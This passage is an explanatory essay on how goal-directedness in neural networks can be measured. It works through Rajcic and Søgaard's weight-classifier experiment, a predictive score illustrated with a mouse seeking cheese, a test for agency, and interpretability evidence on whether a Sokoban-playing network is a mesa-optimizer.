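In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there is no objective way to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. As part of their case, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

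For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same results as 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, so a classifier that looks for a typical value of either weight will find nothing.

The networks' inner activity also differs: if the input is 1, the number in the middle is 2, 1 or −2, depending on the network. So a probe that works on one network may fail on another, and to that extent the objection applies to activity too. But unlike a trained network's weights, activity changes with the situation, so researchers can move a target, see which numbers change, and then change those numbers themselves. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment doesn't test this method.

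It is also doubtful that their networks had goals to find. They separated points into two groups, much as the picture-labelling network sorts pictures. The classifier failed to recover which task had been rewarded in training. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a network's training history from its weights, but it is little evidence about networks that plan.

Once researchers knew what the channels in the Sokoban network stood for, they could read its weights fairly well and see that certain weights extend a path to the next square. The five separately trained networks also had a similar structure, with an average of about 27 channels for box movements in each. They apparently reached the same goal in similar ways, though Rajcic and Søgaard are right that different networks could reach the same goal in quite different ways.

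Their argument about what a goal includes is stronger. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but knows only that it is looking for something yellow. Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things depends on its surroundings as well as its inner states. Someone who finds a state that guides behaviour still has to say what the state represents, as philosophers have found with the frog.

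### A score for a mouse and a nerve

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It compares how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a particular goal with how well we can predict it by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, averaged over many trials.

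Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so it scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If we assume that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese but sometimes goes the wrong way, our best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. This scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement in score, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
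|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, which explains the last row. MacDermott and colleagues say we could add a minus sign in such cases.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score depends on how we describe the situation. If everything yellow in the mouse's world is cheese, "get the cheese" and "get the yellow thing" receive the same score. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a discovery about what the mouse really wants, but we can still use the score to compare two definite proposals, provided we test the mouse in situations where they predict different behavior.

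The measure applies to any variable in a causal model, so we can use it on a component. Suppose a signal in the mouse's brain points to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and a nerve passes the signal on perfectly. The nerve receives no other information, so passing the signal on is the most it could do to help the mouse get the cheese. Because it always does this, it scores 0.69, while the whole mouse scores 0.19. A high score therefore doesn't show that a component pursues anything, since a part can get one by relaying what other parts have computed.

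*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that excludes the nerve. The test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice moves the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice became so bad that the mouse slipped 75 per cent of the time, heading left would give it the 70 per cent chance. A mouse that learned this would change direction, but a nerve with its connections swapped would pass on the same signal as before.

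But this test is very hard to pass. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat fails because it wouldn't adapt if the heater cooled the room. A network whose weights no longer change generally fails too, unless we count the training process as part of the system. The parts of a trained network will rarely pass if the whole network fails.

### Which claims are true of the Sokoban network?

Training certainly rewarded the Sokoban network for getting boxes onto targets, as we can see from the scoring rule.

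The network also behaves as if it pursues this result. It solves levels that weren't in its training data, and its failures on bigger boards seem to come from limited reach, not a different aim. On one kind of zigzag level, it failed on boards larger than 15 by 15 because the activity faded along the path. When the researchers multiplied certain weights by 1.2, it solved such levels up to 25 by 25. But these tests don't show exactly what the result is. It receives each target as a red square, so it might be pursuing red squares, much as the mouse might be pursuing yellow things.

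There is strong evidence that states inside the network represent paths and guide its moves. The evidence that something represents the goal is good but less direct. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the network builds paths backward from the targets. A mark becomes part of a goal when the network uses it to build paths like this. Researchers could test this further by moving a mark to an empty square and seeing whether the network pushes a box there.

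If a mesa-optimizer must have an explicit objective, this network is a borderline case. It does search, since it explores routes and discards those that fail, but it has no separate score for ranking finished plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the strength of the activity plays a similar role, though they admit that it doesn't track the reward properly and that built-in biases can determine which route is chosen.

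The claim that a component pursues the goal has the least support. A "box right" channel records part of a path. The mechanism that chooses between routes keeps whichever signal is stronger, even when it leads to the longer route. Neither detects whether a box has reached a target and then acts on that information.

The best candidate is the whole set of path channels, together with the weights that connect them. It starts from the boxes and targets, abandons routes that hit walls and stops when it has connected a box to a target. But it produces only a path. Getting the box onto the target also requires the rest of the network, which turns the path into moves and takes in the new position after each one. An engineer can still say that the path channels "want" the box on the target, as long as she means that they do the planning for a network that behaves as if it wants this.
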